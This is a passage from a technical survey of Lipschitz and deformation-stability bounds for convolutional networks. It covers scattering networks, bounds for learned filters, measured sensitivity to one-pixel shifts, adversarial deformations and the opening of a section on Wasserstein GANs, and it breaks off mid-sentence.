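The proof applies the same rotation to the channels at every position. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random filters, which leaves their distribution unchanged. The network's behaviour near the original input therefore has the same distribution as its behaviour near any rotated version. Because the activations are odd, changing the input's sign changes the output's sign, and for even d, changing the input's sign is a rotation. At least half of the rotated inputs thus have an output of zero or above, and at least half have an output of zero or below. By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, any set that contains half of them lies close to almost all the others. Almost every rotated input is therefore close to one whose output is on the other side of zero, and with high probability the original input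 is too.

For ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, Daniely proves a similar result with a weaker probability, provided every layer has enough channels. The proofs show that adversarial examples exist but don't provide a way to find them.

A colour photograph has only three channels, so the distance in the theorem is too large to be of interest. If the first layer divides the image into non-overlapping patches, each patch can count as one position, and patches of 16 × 16 pixels give d = 768. Even then, a probability of 95% requires τ of about 11, and the guaranteed distance can be up to 39% of the image's length when the patches are very similar.

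Random weights also cannot fully explain why trained networks are fragile. For a CIFAR-10 photograph at a distance of about 14 from the average image, the random linear score typically changes sign within about 0.25 of the photograph. In Brau and colleagues' example, the trained ResNet-56 changed its answer at a distance of 0.07.

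## Why scattering networks are stable to deformation

The Lipschitz bounds so far measure a change to an image by how much its pixel values change. By this measure, moving the content of an image slightly can be a large change. For example, in a black 28 × 28 image with a white vertical line one pixel wide, shifting the line by one pixel turns 28 pixels black and 28 others white, a Euclidean distance of √56 ≈ 7.5. Shifting it by ten pixels gives the same distance, and erasing it gives only √28 ≈ 5.3. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore allows a network's output to change more when the line shifts by one pixel than when it is erased, and a certified radius of 1 does not cover either change.

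A deformation moves the points of an image instead of changing their brightness. Let f(x) be the brightness at the point x, and let τ(x) be a displacement that varies smoothly from point to point. The deformed image is

L_τ f(x) = f(x − τ(x)).

A constant τ shifts the image, τ(x) = sx stretches it, and other choices bend it. Two numbers describe the size of a deformation: the largest displacement, ‖τ‖_∞, and the largest rate at which the displacement changes from point to point, ‖∇τ‖_∞. The second is the Lipschitz constant of τ. It is 0 for a shift and |s| for a stretch, and if it is below 1, the image cannot fold over itself.

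Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, looked for a representation Φ that ignores translations and satisfies

‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ C‖f‖(‖∇τ‖_∞ + ‖Hτ‖_∞),

where Hτ contains the second derivatives of τ and ‖f‖² is the integral of f². This is a Lipschitz condition in which the size of the deformation replaces pixel distance. The bound does not contain ‖τ‖_∞, so a displacement can be large as long as neighbouring points move together. Mallat also required Φ to be non-expansive, meaning that its ordinary Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and to keep the fine detail of the image. Without this last requirement, Φ = 0 would be a solution. Complete invariance to deformation would be too much to ask, because, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, one can deform a 1 into a 7.

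### Why the Fourier magnitude fails

Shifting an image changes only the phases of its Fourier transform, so the magnitudes |f̂(ω)| are exactly invariant to translation. But these magnitudes are not stable to stretching.

The signal f(x) = e^{iξx}e^{−x²/2} is a wave of frequency ξ under a bump about one unit wide. Its Fourier magnitude is a single peak at ξ, also about one unit wide. Stretching the signal by a factor of 1/(1 − s) moves the peak from ξ to (1 − s)ξ. With s = 0.01 and ξ = 4, the peak moves by 0.04, and the Fourier magnitude changes by about 3% of its L² norm. With the same s but ξ = 400, the peak moves by 4 and hardly overlaps its old position. The magnitude then changes by about 1.4 times its norm, nearly as much as it would if the two signals had no frequencies in common.

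Increasing ξ while keeping sξ = 4 makes the stretch as small as one likes, but the change remains about 1.4. No constant C can therefore satisfy Mallat's condition. (Mallat gives the change as |s||ξ|‖f‖, which can hold only until the peaks separate, but the conclusion is the same.)

Bruna and Mallat show that shifting each image to a standard position, for example by centring its brightest point, has the same weakness at high frequencies. The Fourier magnitude also discards too much information to distinguish some very different signals. A single bright point and the wave e^{ix²}, whose frequency rises steadily, both have a constant Fourier magnitude.

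One remedy is to use wavelets, which are filters whose frequency bands widen in proportion to their center frequency. A 1% stretch shifts a frequency of 400 by 4, which is 4% of the half-width of a band that extends 100 to either side. The same stretch shifts a frequency of 4 by 0.04, which is also 4% of the half-width if the band there extends 1 to either side. The stretch therefore has the same small effect at every frequency.

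### Building the network

A scattering network repeats three operations, none of which involves training.

**Wavelet filters.** A wavelet ψ is a short wave under a localized bump, ψ(x) = e^{iη·x}θ(x), with an average of zero. Shrinking and rotating it gives a family of filters ψ_λ, where λ stands for a scale and a direction. Halving the wavelet's width doubles both its frequency and its bandwidth. A smooth averaging filter φ_J, with a width of about 2^J pixels, covers the remaining low frequencies. Mallat chooses the filters so that together they preserve energy:

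‖f ∗ φ_J‖² + Σ_λ ‖f ∗ ψ_λ‖² = ‖f‖².

The filtered image f ∗ ψ_λ moves when the image moves, and its average over all positions is zero because the wavelet averages to zero. The network therefore takes the absolute value of the complex number at each point, |f ∗ ψ_λ|, which removes the rapid oscillation but keeps its strength. For example, if f contains waves of frequencies 100 and 104 in the same band, the absolute value oscillates at the difference, 4.

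The network then averages |f ∗ ψ_λ| by blurring it with φ_J. The output, |f ∗ ψ_λ| ∗ φ_J, hardly changes when the image shifts by much less than 2^J pixels.

The blur also removes detail, such as the variation at frequency 4 if 2^J is large. To recover it, the network applies the wavelets again to each unblurred |f ∗ ψ_λ|, takes absolute values and averages:

| |f ∗ ψ_λ₁| ∗ ψ_λ₂ | ∗ φ_J.

A scattering network can repeat the wavelet filtering and absolute value any number of times, and it outputs the averages from every layer. Each absolute value moves energy to lower frequencies, so a second wavelet produces little output unless its frequency is lower than the first one's. Leaving out all other pairs of wavelets keeps the network small. With six directions, three scales and two layers of wavelets, there are 1 + 18 + 108 = 127 output channels.

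Scattering networks need few layers in practice. Bruna and Mallat measured how the energy of photographs is divided among the outputs. At a small averaging scale, 2^J = 8, the blur f ∗ φ_J contained 76% of the energy, the first wavelet layer 22% and the second 1.5%. At 2^J = 128, the first layer contained 73%, the second 22%, the third 3.6% and the fourth 0.25%. A network that averages over larger regions therefore needs more layers to recover what the averaging removes.

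### Why distances never grow

The scattering network is non-expansive. Consider two images f and h. Let D_m be the total squared distance between their unblurred signals at layer m, with D_0 = ‖f − h‖², and let O_m be the squared distance between the averages that the network outputs from that layer. The filters preserve energy, so they also preserve the distance between two signals. Taking absolute values cannot increase it, since ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|. Each layer therefore satisfies

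O_m + D_{m+1} ≤ D_m.

Adding these inequalities cancels the intermediate distances and leaves O_0 + O_1 + O_2 + … ≤ D_0. The left side is the squared distance between the two complete outputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product bound would treat the blurred outputs and the signals passed to the next layer as separate branches, without accounting for the fact that they share the same energy.

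With h = 0, the same argument shows that the output contains all of the image's energy if the energy left in the unblurred signals goes to zero with depth. Mallat proved that it does for wavelets that satisfy a technical condition, so this result rules out the trivial solution Φ = 0. But the energy can take many layers to reach the output. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (2024) proves that, for any given rate, there are signals whose remaining energy decays more slowly.

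### The deformation theorem

Let S be a scattering network that outputs m layers, counting the plain blur as one. Mallat's theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for every twice-differentiable displacement τ with ‖∇τ‖_∞ ≤ ½,

‖S(L_τ f) − S(f)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖f‖ · K(τ),

K(τ) = 2^(−J)‖τ‖_∞ + ‖∇τ‖_∞ · max(log(‖Δτ‖_∞/‖∇τ‖_∞), 1) + ‖Hτ‖_∞.

Here ‖Δτ‖_∞ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. The terms have the following meanings:

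- 2^(−J)‖τ‖_∞ is the cost of moving points at all. For a pure shift, it is the only term. A two-pixel shift contributes ¼ when 2^J = 8 and 1/16 when 2^J = 32.
- The term with ‖∇τ‖_∞ is the cost of stretching. If a 200-pixel-wide image stretches horizontally by 1% about its centre, ‖∇τ‖_∞ is 0.01 and the edges move one pixel in opposite directions, so the term is 0.01 × log 200 ≈ 0.05. It is the same for fine and coarse stripes.
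- ‖Hτ‖_∞ is the cost of uneven stretching. It is zero for a uniform stretch and small for a gentle bend.

The theorem does not give the value of C, so it describes how the change scales but gives no numerical guarantee for a particular image. The scaling with the stretch is correct because stretching an image by s increases its length ‖f‖ by at least s‖f‖/2, and the full network preserves length, so its output must change by at least that much.

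For images confined to a fixed region, Mallat shows that the first term disappears when the averaging scale 2^J is at least ‖τ‖_∞/‖∇τ‖_∞. This leaves ‖∇τ‖_∞ + ‖Hτ‖_∞, as in the original requirement, multiplied by a constant that depends on the region.

For a network with infinitely many layers, the sum of the norms of the unblurred signals at all layers replaces m‖f‖, so the theorem applies only if this sum is finite. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* shows that any signal has others arbitrarily close to it for which the sum is infinite, but that the sum is finite for mildly regular signals if the wavelets have limited bandwidth. The networks people use have two or three wavelet layers, so this restriction doesn't affect them.

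### Which design choice controls which term

The proof compares deforming the image and then applying the network with applying the network and then deforming its output. Deforming the image changes the network's output by at most the difference between these two results plus the change caused by deforming the output.

The averaging makes the output smooth on a scale of 2^J pixels, so moving its points by up to ‖τ‖_∞ changes it by a fraction of about 2^(−J)‖τ‖_∞.

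The absolute value adds no error because it acts on each point separately, so taking it before or after moving the points gives the same result. This is why Mallat used it to remove the oscillation instead of a more obvious method, which is to multiply the filtered image by the opposite wave and align its phase. That method leads back to the Fourier magnitude. It does not commute with stretching, and even the slightest stretch can produce the largest possible error.

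The only remaining error comes from the filters. In one dimension, deforming f and then filtering it gives, at the point x,

∫ f(u − τ(u)) ψ(x − u) du.

Filtering first and then deforming gives, after a change of variables,

∫ f(u − τ(u)) ψ(x − u − [τ(x) − τ(u)]) (1 − τ′(u)) du.

The factor 1 − τ′(u) differs from 1 by at most ‖∇τ‖_∞. The argument of ψ also shifts by τ(x) − τ(u), which is at most ‖∇τ‖_∞ · |x − u|. A wavelet of width w is close to zero unless |x − u| is less than about w, so wherever it is not negligible, its argument shifts by at most about ‖∇τ‖_∞ · w, a fraction ‖∇τ‖_∞ of its width. Since a wavelet oscillates only a few times within its width, the filter changes by a similarly small fraction at every scale.

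By contrast, the argument of a sinusoid under a window of fixed width can move by ‖∇τ‖_∞ times the width of the window, which may be several wavelengths at high frequencies. Getter and Trapasso (2026) prove in *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* that other filters whose bands are too narrow for their frequency are unstable for a similar reason.

Each layer adds at most one such filtering error, and later layers cannot enlarge it because they are non-expansive, which explains the factor m. The hard part of Mallat's proof is adding up the errors over all scales, which produces the logarithm and the second derivative. Mallat notes that max(J, 1) can replace the logarithm, so the bound may get worse as the number of scales increases.

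*Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) avoids this growth in a related network for one-dimensional signals. The network replaces the convolutions with wavelet operations on a grid of intervals and averages the results over random shifts of the grid. For smooth wavelets and twice-differentiable displacements, the constant in its stability bound does not depend on the number of scales. With a single grid, the error for a uniform stretch grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of scales whenever a certain constant is positive, as it was in every case Chung computed.

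### Rougher displacements

Mallat's theorem requires second derivatives, which some displacements used in image analysis do not have. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, weaken this condition. They require only that the gradient satisfy

|∇τ(x) − ∇τ(y)| ≤ M|x − y|^α

for some α between 0 and 1. The smallest such M then replaces ‖Hτ‖_∞ in the theorem. With α = ½, for example, the gradient may change as abruptly as the square root does at zero, where the second derivative is infinite.

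They also show that a small displacement does not guarantee a small change in the network's output if the displacement's gradient stays large. Their example starts with a fixed signal and a fixed displacement with slopes of up to ½, and shrinks both by a factor of 2^n. As n increases, the largest displacement falls towards zero, but the slopes stay the same and the deformation always changes the output by at least a fixed amount. This is consistent with Mallat's theorem, whose gradient term does not shrink either.

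Displacements whose gradient is bounded but may jump fall between these two results. Enlarging the image, the displacement and the averaging window together changes ‖Hτ‖_∞ but leaves 2^(−J)‖τ‖_∞ and ‖∇τ‖_∞ unchanged. This suggests that the last two quantities should be enough for a bound without the logarithm. Nicola and Trapasso considered this too difficult to prove, but they proved a bound close to it for signals with no frequencies above R. Their bound has an extra factor of (1 + 2^J R)^ε on the gradient term, for any ε > 0, and a logarithmic factor on the displacement term. It relies on an assumption about how energy decays through the layers, which is known to hold in one dimension for suitable filters.

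### Digits, textures and photographs

A Lipschitz bound on the effect of deformations also makes classification easier, because small deformations then change the output almost linearly. Bruna and Mallat used this in a simple classifier that describes each class by its average output and the main directions in which its members vary. It assigns a new image to the class whose description fits best. They also tried a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can draw curved boundaries. The table shows the error rate on MNIST, in per cent, of the better classifier for each representation.

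| Training images | Raw pixels | Fourier magnitude in small windows | Scattering, two wavelet layers | Trained convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.5 | 7.35 | 4.7 | 7.18 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.03 | 1.52 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Scattering had the lowest error in all three rows, and its lead over the trained network was largest when there were few images from which to learn filters. Even a single layer of wavelets did better than the Fourier magnitudes, with an error of 0.62% on the full training set. This supports the theory, since both representations averaged over windows of 8 pixels and differed mainly in their filters.

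On CUReT, photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewing angles, the error was 1% with Fourier magnitudes, 0.5% with one wavelet layer and 0.2% with two. The best earlier method that Bruna and Mallat list had an error of 1.53%. The second layer helps because two textures can contain the same amount of every frequency in different arrangements. *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (2014) extended the construction to rotations.

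Photographs of objects were harder to classify. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reports an accuracy of 81.5% on CIFAR-10, and slightly more after selecting the most useful features. *Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (2015) compares the resulting error of 17.8% with 9.8% for trained convolutional networks of the time. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues trained a classifier with two hidden layers on scattering outputs. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring classes for 65.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet and 94.1% for a 152-layer residual network. They explain that images of the same digit or texture differ mainly by shifts and deformations, whereas photographs of the same kind of object also differ in structure and background. Stability to deformation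 does not make a network less sensitive to these additional differences.

Adding trained layers closed most of this gap. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), ten trained layers on top of a scattering network had a top-five error of 11.4% on ImageNet, compared with 11.1% for the fully trained ResNet-18. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) matched AlexNet with trained layers that combined information from different positions only at the end. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, kept every spatial filter fixed and trained only the mixing of channels at each position and the final classifier. Their network matched ResNet-18's accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A network can therefore reach this accuracy with wavelets as its spatial filters, as long as it learns how to combine channels. For such hybrids, the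 deformation bound must be multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the trained layers, which may be large.

Fixed scattering networks no longer compete with trained networks on large photograph collections. Researchers still use them where data are scarce or where they need to know what each feature measures, and Getter and Trapasso list applications in quantum chemistry and cosmology. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) initialize a texture classifier with the weights of a scattering network and limit how far training can move them, so that the trained network keeps roughly the same interpretation. Under a stability condition on the network, their bound on the generalization gap is proportional to the distance the weights may move and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images.

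## Deformation stability in general and trained convolutional networks

Mallat's deformation theorem covers only fixed wavelets, whereas training can produce filters whose outputs change a lot under small displacements. *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski and Bölcskei, 2015) extends the theory to almost arbitrary filters by assuming instead that the images themselves change little when deformed.

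### Any filters, but smooth images

Their network branches like a scattering network, with one filter in each layer producing output and the rest feeding the next layer. The filters g_λ can be wavelets, random filters or learned filters. The activation can be a ReLU, tanh or any other Lipschitz function that maps zero to zero. Each layer can pool by averaging or subsampling, but not by max pooling.

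The condition on the filters concerns their energy,

B = max over frequencies ω of Σ_λ |ĝ_λ(ω)|².

For example, the filters [½, ½] and [½, −½] have B = 1. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the activation and R that of the pooling. If every layer satisfies B ≤ 1 and BL²R² ≤ 1, the whole network Φ is non-expansive, for the same reason as a scattering network. Scaling the filters down is enough to meet the condition, but it also shrinks a classifier's margins.

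For images with no frequencies above a limit Ω, Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove that

‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ ‖L_τ f − f‖ ≤ CΩ‖τ‖_∞‖f‖,

as long as no partial derivative of the displacement exceeds ¼ in an image. The first inequality uses only the fact that Φ is non-expansive, and the second does not involve the network at all. The bound therefore holds equally for Φ(f) = f, the raw pixels, and does not show that the network makes an image any more stable.

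A one-pixel shift changes a wave that repeats every 100 pixels by 2 sin(π/100), or 6% of its Euclidean norm, and a wave that repeats every 4 pixels by 141%. Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that their bound is effectively void for images with a large bandwidth, which include many photographs. They cite related bounds proportional to ‖τ‖_∞^α for images with sharp edges. For example, when a straight edge moves by t, the pixels that change fill a strip of width t, so the Euclidean distance between the two images grows as √t.

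Their result on pure shifts does depend on the architecture. If the layers pool by factors S_1, …, S_n, a shift by t changes the output of layer n by at most a constant times |t|/(S_1 · … · S_n). Each pooling step shrinks the signal and the shift but not the width of the output filter. Five layers that each pool by a factor of 2 reduce the bound by a factor of 32.

*Deep convolutional neural networks based on the special affine Fourier transform* (2026) replaces the ordinary Fourier transform with a more general one, but its deformation bounds still require a class of signals that are insensitive to deformation. Chung's bound does not grow with the number of scales and needs no such restriction on the signals, but it relies on fixed wavelet operations.

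### Lipschitz bounds from filter energy

Wiatowski and Bölcskei's network also filters every signal separately, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer in a trained network adds up filtered versions of all its input channels. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) extends the Lipschitz analysis to networks that merge signals. Adding K signals can increase the squared distance by a factor of K, as happens when all K change in the same way, but taking their maximum at each point never increases it.

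The same researchers turned the analysis into a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). Start with two inputs at squared distance y_0 = 1. Let y_m be the squared distance between the signals that layer m passes on, and z_m the squared distance between the features it outputs. The program maximizes z_1 + … + z_M subject to

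y_m + z_m ≤ B_m y_{m−1}, y_m ≤ B′_m y_{m−1} and z_m ≤ B″_m y_{m−1}.

Here B_m is the energy of all the layer's filters, B′_m is the energy of the filters feeding the next layer, and B″_m is the energy of the output filter. The square root of the maximum bounds the Lipschitz constant. In a scattering network all three energies are 1, and the program gives a constant of exactly 1. In a four-layer example with unequal energies it gives √2.87 ≈ 1.69, while multiplying the layers' worst cases gives 2.03. The program's bound is smaller because, like the proof for scattering networks, it doesn't count the same energy twice.

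AlexNet and the deeper image classifier GoogLeNet output nothing from intermediate layers, so the program reduces to the product bound for both. The table compares this bound with two measurements on ImageNet photographs, considering only the convolutional layers.

| Network | Bound from filter energy | Largest local constant at 500 images | Largest ratio among a million pairs of images |
|---|---|---|---|
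| Scattering network | 1 | – | – |
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 1.44 | 0.0073 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.67 × 10¹² | – | 0.048 |

The bound for AlexNet may be too low by a factor of four, because the calculation follows Szegedy and colleagues' formula for layers with stride, which contains the error described earlier.

The last column is a poor guide to robustness. Two photographs are far apart, so the ratio between them averages the slope over a long distance, while the steepest slope at each photograph extends only a short way. This is why the local constants are up to 200 times larger. The value of 1.44 is only a lower bound on the true constant, although the paper describes it as nearly exact. Replacing GoogLeNet's ReLUs with the identity raised its largest ratio from 0.048 to 1,100, so the activations remove much of the sensitivity that a product of layer norms includes.

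### A bound that covers learned filters

Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, prove a stronger deformation bound by separating what a layer learns from how it moves information between positions. They divide each layer into three steps:

1. Collect the patch of values around each point.
2. Apply the same function to every patch. In a ReLU network, this function multiplies the patch by the learned filters and applies the ReLU.
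3. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter of width σ_k.

Only the second step involves learned weights. Because it applies the same operation at every position, applying it before or after a deformation gives the same result, as with the absolute value in a scattering network. The errors come from collecting patches and blurring.

A deformation changes the offset between a patch's centre and another of its points by at most ‖∇τ‖_∞ times their distance. Suppose the patch radius is at most κσ_{k−1}, where σ_{k−1} is the width of the previous blur. The offset then changes by at most κ‖∇τ‖_∞ blur widths, so the blurred values change by a similarly small fraction, whatever the filters are. If the function in the second step has Lipschitz constant at most 1, the result for n layers is

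‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C_1(1 + n)‖∇τ‖_∞ + (C_2/σ_n)‖τ‖_∞)‖x‖.

As in Mallat's theorem, the displacement matters only relative to the width of the final blur. The bound does not contain second derivatives, but it requires a slight blur of the input before the first layer. If this blur preserves finer detail, the network needs more layers to reach a given width of the final blur. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the resolution, whereas Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound grows in proportion to the resolution.

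The constant C_1 increases roughly as κ³ for images, which favours small patches and many layers. Suppose the blur has to become 64 times wider between the first layer and the last. With κ = 2 and a doubling at each layer, this takes six layers, and the factor κ³(1 + n) is 8 × 7 = 56. With κ = 8 and an eightfold widening at each layer, it takes only two layers, but the factor is 512 × 3 = 1,536. In tests with two-layer networks on handwritten digits, larger patches made the representation less stable.

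### One norm for stability and complexity

To study what networks learn on top of such a representation, Bietti and Mairal choose a fixed function for the second step. It maps each patch into an infinite-dimensional space large enough to contain many possible learned filters with their activations. A trained network f can then be written as a linear score, f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ contains no learned weights. Functions of this form make up a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the norm ‖f‖ is the length of the network's weight vector in it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

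|f(L_τ x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖.

The second factor, the distance between the two representations, is small for small deformations, so the score is stable if ‖f‖ is small. This norm also measures complexity, since it appears in a standard generalization bound for this space. The inequality also implies that a task is hard if two images that are deformed copies of each other need scores of γ and −γ, because ‖f‖ must then be at least 2γ divided by the distance between their representations.

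The filters provide an upper limit on ‖f‖:

‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² C²(‖W_n‖² C²(‖W_{n−1}‖² … C²(‖W_1‖²) … )).

Here w contains the final layer's weights, W_k contains the filters of layer k, and C² is an increasing function that depends on the activation. If the activation is linear, C²(t) = t and the limit is the product of the norms. For some smooth activations, keeping every norm at or below 1 also keeps ‖f‖ at or below 1.

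The ReLU has a kink and does not belong to this space. For ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal instead apply the three-step argument directly to the learned layers:

|f(L_τ x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W_1‖₂ · … · ‖W_n‖₂ · (C_1(1 + n)‖∇τ‖_∞ + (C_2/σ_n)‖τ‖_∞)‖x‖.

This version does not directly give a generalization bound. Its norms are also larger than the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a filter of h × w pixels, ‖W_k‖₂ equals √(hw) times the norm of the reshaped kernel, which is the upper limit derived earlier for a convolution. With layers like GoogLeNet's, the product of these norms would be at least 10¹³, so the bound would allow even a tiny deformation to change the scores completely. Bietti and Mairal note that ordinary training does little to control them.

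The theories therefore describe different parts of a trained network:

| Theory | Filters | What keeps the bound small | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallat | Fixed wavelets | Little stretching, wide averaging | Learned filters |
| Wiatowski and Bölcskei | Any, after scaling | Smooth images, small displacements | Sums over channels, max-pooling |
| Bietti and Mairal, function space | Learned | Little stretching, small patches, small ‖f‖ | ReLUs |
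| Bietti and Mairal, ReLU version | Learned | Little stretching, small patches, small filter norms | Networks that do not blur between layers |

### One-pixel shifts

A shift does not stretch the image, so these theories all predict that a network with enough averaging will barely react to a shift of one pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on six trained classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped each photograph and moved the crop by one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels and moved it by one pixel. In two further tests, they filled in the background or enlarged the small photograph by one pixel.

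Three networks from the PyTorch library changed their top answer for 6% to 7% of photographs in the cropping test and for 18% to 20% on the black background. A version of ResNet-50 from another library, Keras, did worse, changing its answer for 14% in the cropping test and 29% on the black background. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every photograph without searching for a harmful one, so these were not adversarial examples. The probability of the original top class moved by an average of 3 to 9 percentage points, so the changes were not only near-ties between classes.

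The main cause is subsampling. Suppose a unit responds with 1 when part of an object is exactly at its centre and with 0 otherwise, and the next layer keeps only the even pixels. The sum over the remaining pixels is 1 if the part lies on an even pixel and 0 if it lies on an odd one. A broader response of ½, 1, ½ avoids this, because the sum is 1 when the part lies on an even pixel and ½ + ½ = 1 when it lies on an odd one.

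The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per period of the highest frequency present. Azulay and Weiss prove that averaging over all positions gives exact invariance to shifts if every subsampled feature map meets this requirement, or if the network never subsamples. This holds for any learned filters, as long as nothing moves past the image's edge. In networks that don't meet the requirement, exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor. That factor is 60 for the classifier InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 shifts.

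Wiatowski and Bölcskei's theorem on shifts does not cover this problem because it models subsampling as shrinking a continuous image. On a pixel grid, subsampling also turns high frequencies into false low ones, which is called aliasing. Azulay and Weiss's measurements fit this explanation. They trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions in early layers, and that the share rose with depth.

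Training on shifted images helps mainly with images that resemble the training set, which may be why the unusual black backgrounds caused more errors than cropping. Blurring feature maps before subsampling also solved only part of the problem. The ReLU adds to the difficulty because it cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, creating corners that contain new high frequencies. According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), modern networks are still not robust to small, realistic transformations.

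### What training does to stability

Pooling layers were long the standard explanation for tolerance to deformation, but later architectures largely dropped them without losing accuracy. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) compared networks with and without pooling. They deformed ImageNet photographs by moving a 5 × 5 grid of control points by up to 10 pixels in each direction and interpolating smoothly between them. For CIFAR-10, they used a 3 × 3 grid and up to 2 pixels. At each layer, they measured the distance between the outputs for an image and its deformed copy, divided by the median distance between the outputs for unrelated images.

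Before training, networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to deformation than networks with strided convolutions. Training made the pooled networks more sensitive, and both kinds ended up with nearly the same sensitivity at every layer. On CIFAR-10, networks using five methods of reducing resolution also converged to similar patterns of sensitivity. Pooling therefore initially gave more stability than the task required.

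Much of the learned stability came from smooth filters. Ruderman and colleagues measured a filter's roughness as the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A constant filter scores 0, and their random initial filters scored about 1.87. Training lowered the score on both data sets. Smoothing the random filters before training made networks more stable, and training on artificial tasks with stronger deformations within each class led to smoother filters. A smooth filter acts much like a coarser filter combined with a blur, so training can supply some of the blurring that Bietti and Mairal's theorem assumes.

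Deformation stability depends on the labels as well as the images. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the architectures no longer converged to a similar pattern of sensitivity. A convolutional architecture thus does not determine the degree of stability before training, and more stability is not always better for classification.

In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by comparing networks' accuracy. They drew random smooth deformations of a fixed size from the maximum-entropy distribution, which makes as few further assumptions as possible. Stability to these deformations did not correlate strongly with accuracy. Accuracy correlated more strongly with R_f, a network's sensitivity to deformations relative to its sensitivity to generic changes such as noise.

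R_f was around 1 before training and fell by several powers of ten in the best architectures. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately

0.2√R_f.

An R_f of 0.01 thus corresponds to an error of 2%, and an R_f of 0.04 to 4%. A low R_f means that the network has learned to be insensitive to deformations in particular, whereas a network can be stable to deformation just because it responds little to any change. Bietti and Mairal's bound can explain a low R_f, because it may be far smaller for a deformation than for noise with the same pixel distance. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound cannot, because it is the same for all changes with the same pixel distance. The correlation does not show that lowering R_f would by itself reduce the error, because better training could lower both.

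### Adversarial deformations

Ruderman, Petrini and their colleagues tested typical deformations, but a network can tolerate almost all of these and still fail on a carefully chosen one. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) searched for such deformations in *ADef*. To first order, moving the points of an image f by τ changes the brightness at x by −τ(x)·∇f(x), so the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels also shows which way to move each point. ADef takes a gradient step to find a small deformation, applies it to the image and repeats.

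Alaifari and colleagues demonstrated the attack on convolutional networks for MNIST and on two ImageNet classifiers, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. The attack shows that convolution and pooling alone do not make a network stable to small deformations. This is consistent with the theorems, because their bounds for ordinary trained networks are far too large to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

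## The Lipschitz constraint in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D receives a real or a generated sample and outputs the probability that it is real. The discriminator tries to maximize

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

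where x is a real sample, and the generator tries to make the same quantity small. The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change a generated sample so that it looks more real. A Lipschitz limit on the discriminator therefore affects what the generator can learn.

### Why the original objective can be flat

Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number θ. If θ is not 0, a perfect discriminator outputs 1 at 0 and 0 at θ, and the objective is 0. The objective is the same for θ = 5 and θ = 0.001, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero and gives the generator no direction to move. The objective drops to −2 log 2, or about −1.39, only at θ = 0, where the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2.

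With an optimal discriminator, the objective equals 2 · JS − 2 log 2, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. The divergence equals log 2 whenever the distributions do not overlap, however close they are.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed minimizing the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the two point masses it is |θ|, so it falls steadily as θ approaches 0. Arjovsky and colleagues' own example is two parallel line segments a distance |θ| apart, which give the same values. They argue that images are similar, because real and generated images lie on thin surfaces in pixel space that barely intersect. They also prove that the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the weights of a feed-forward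 generator, which is not true of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Where the 1-Lipschitz condition comes from

For a real distribution P and a generated distribution Q, the Wasserstein distance is

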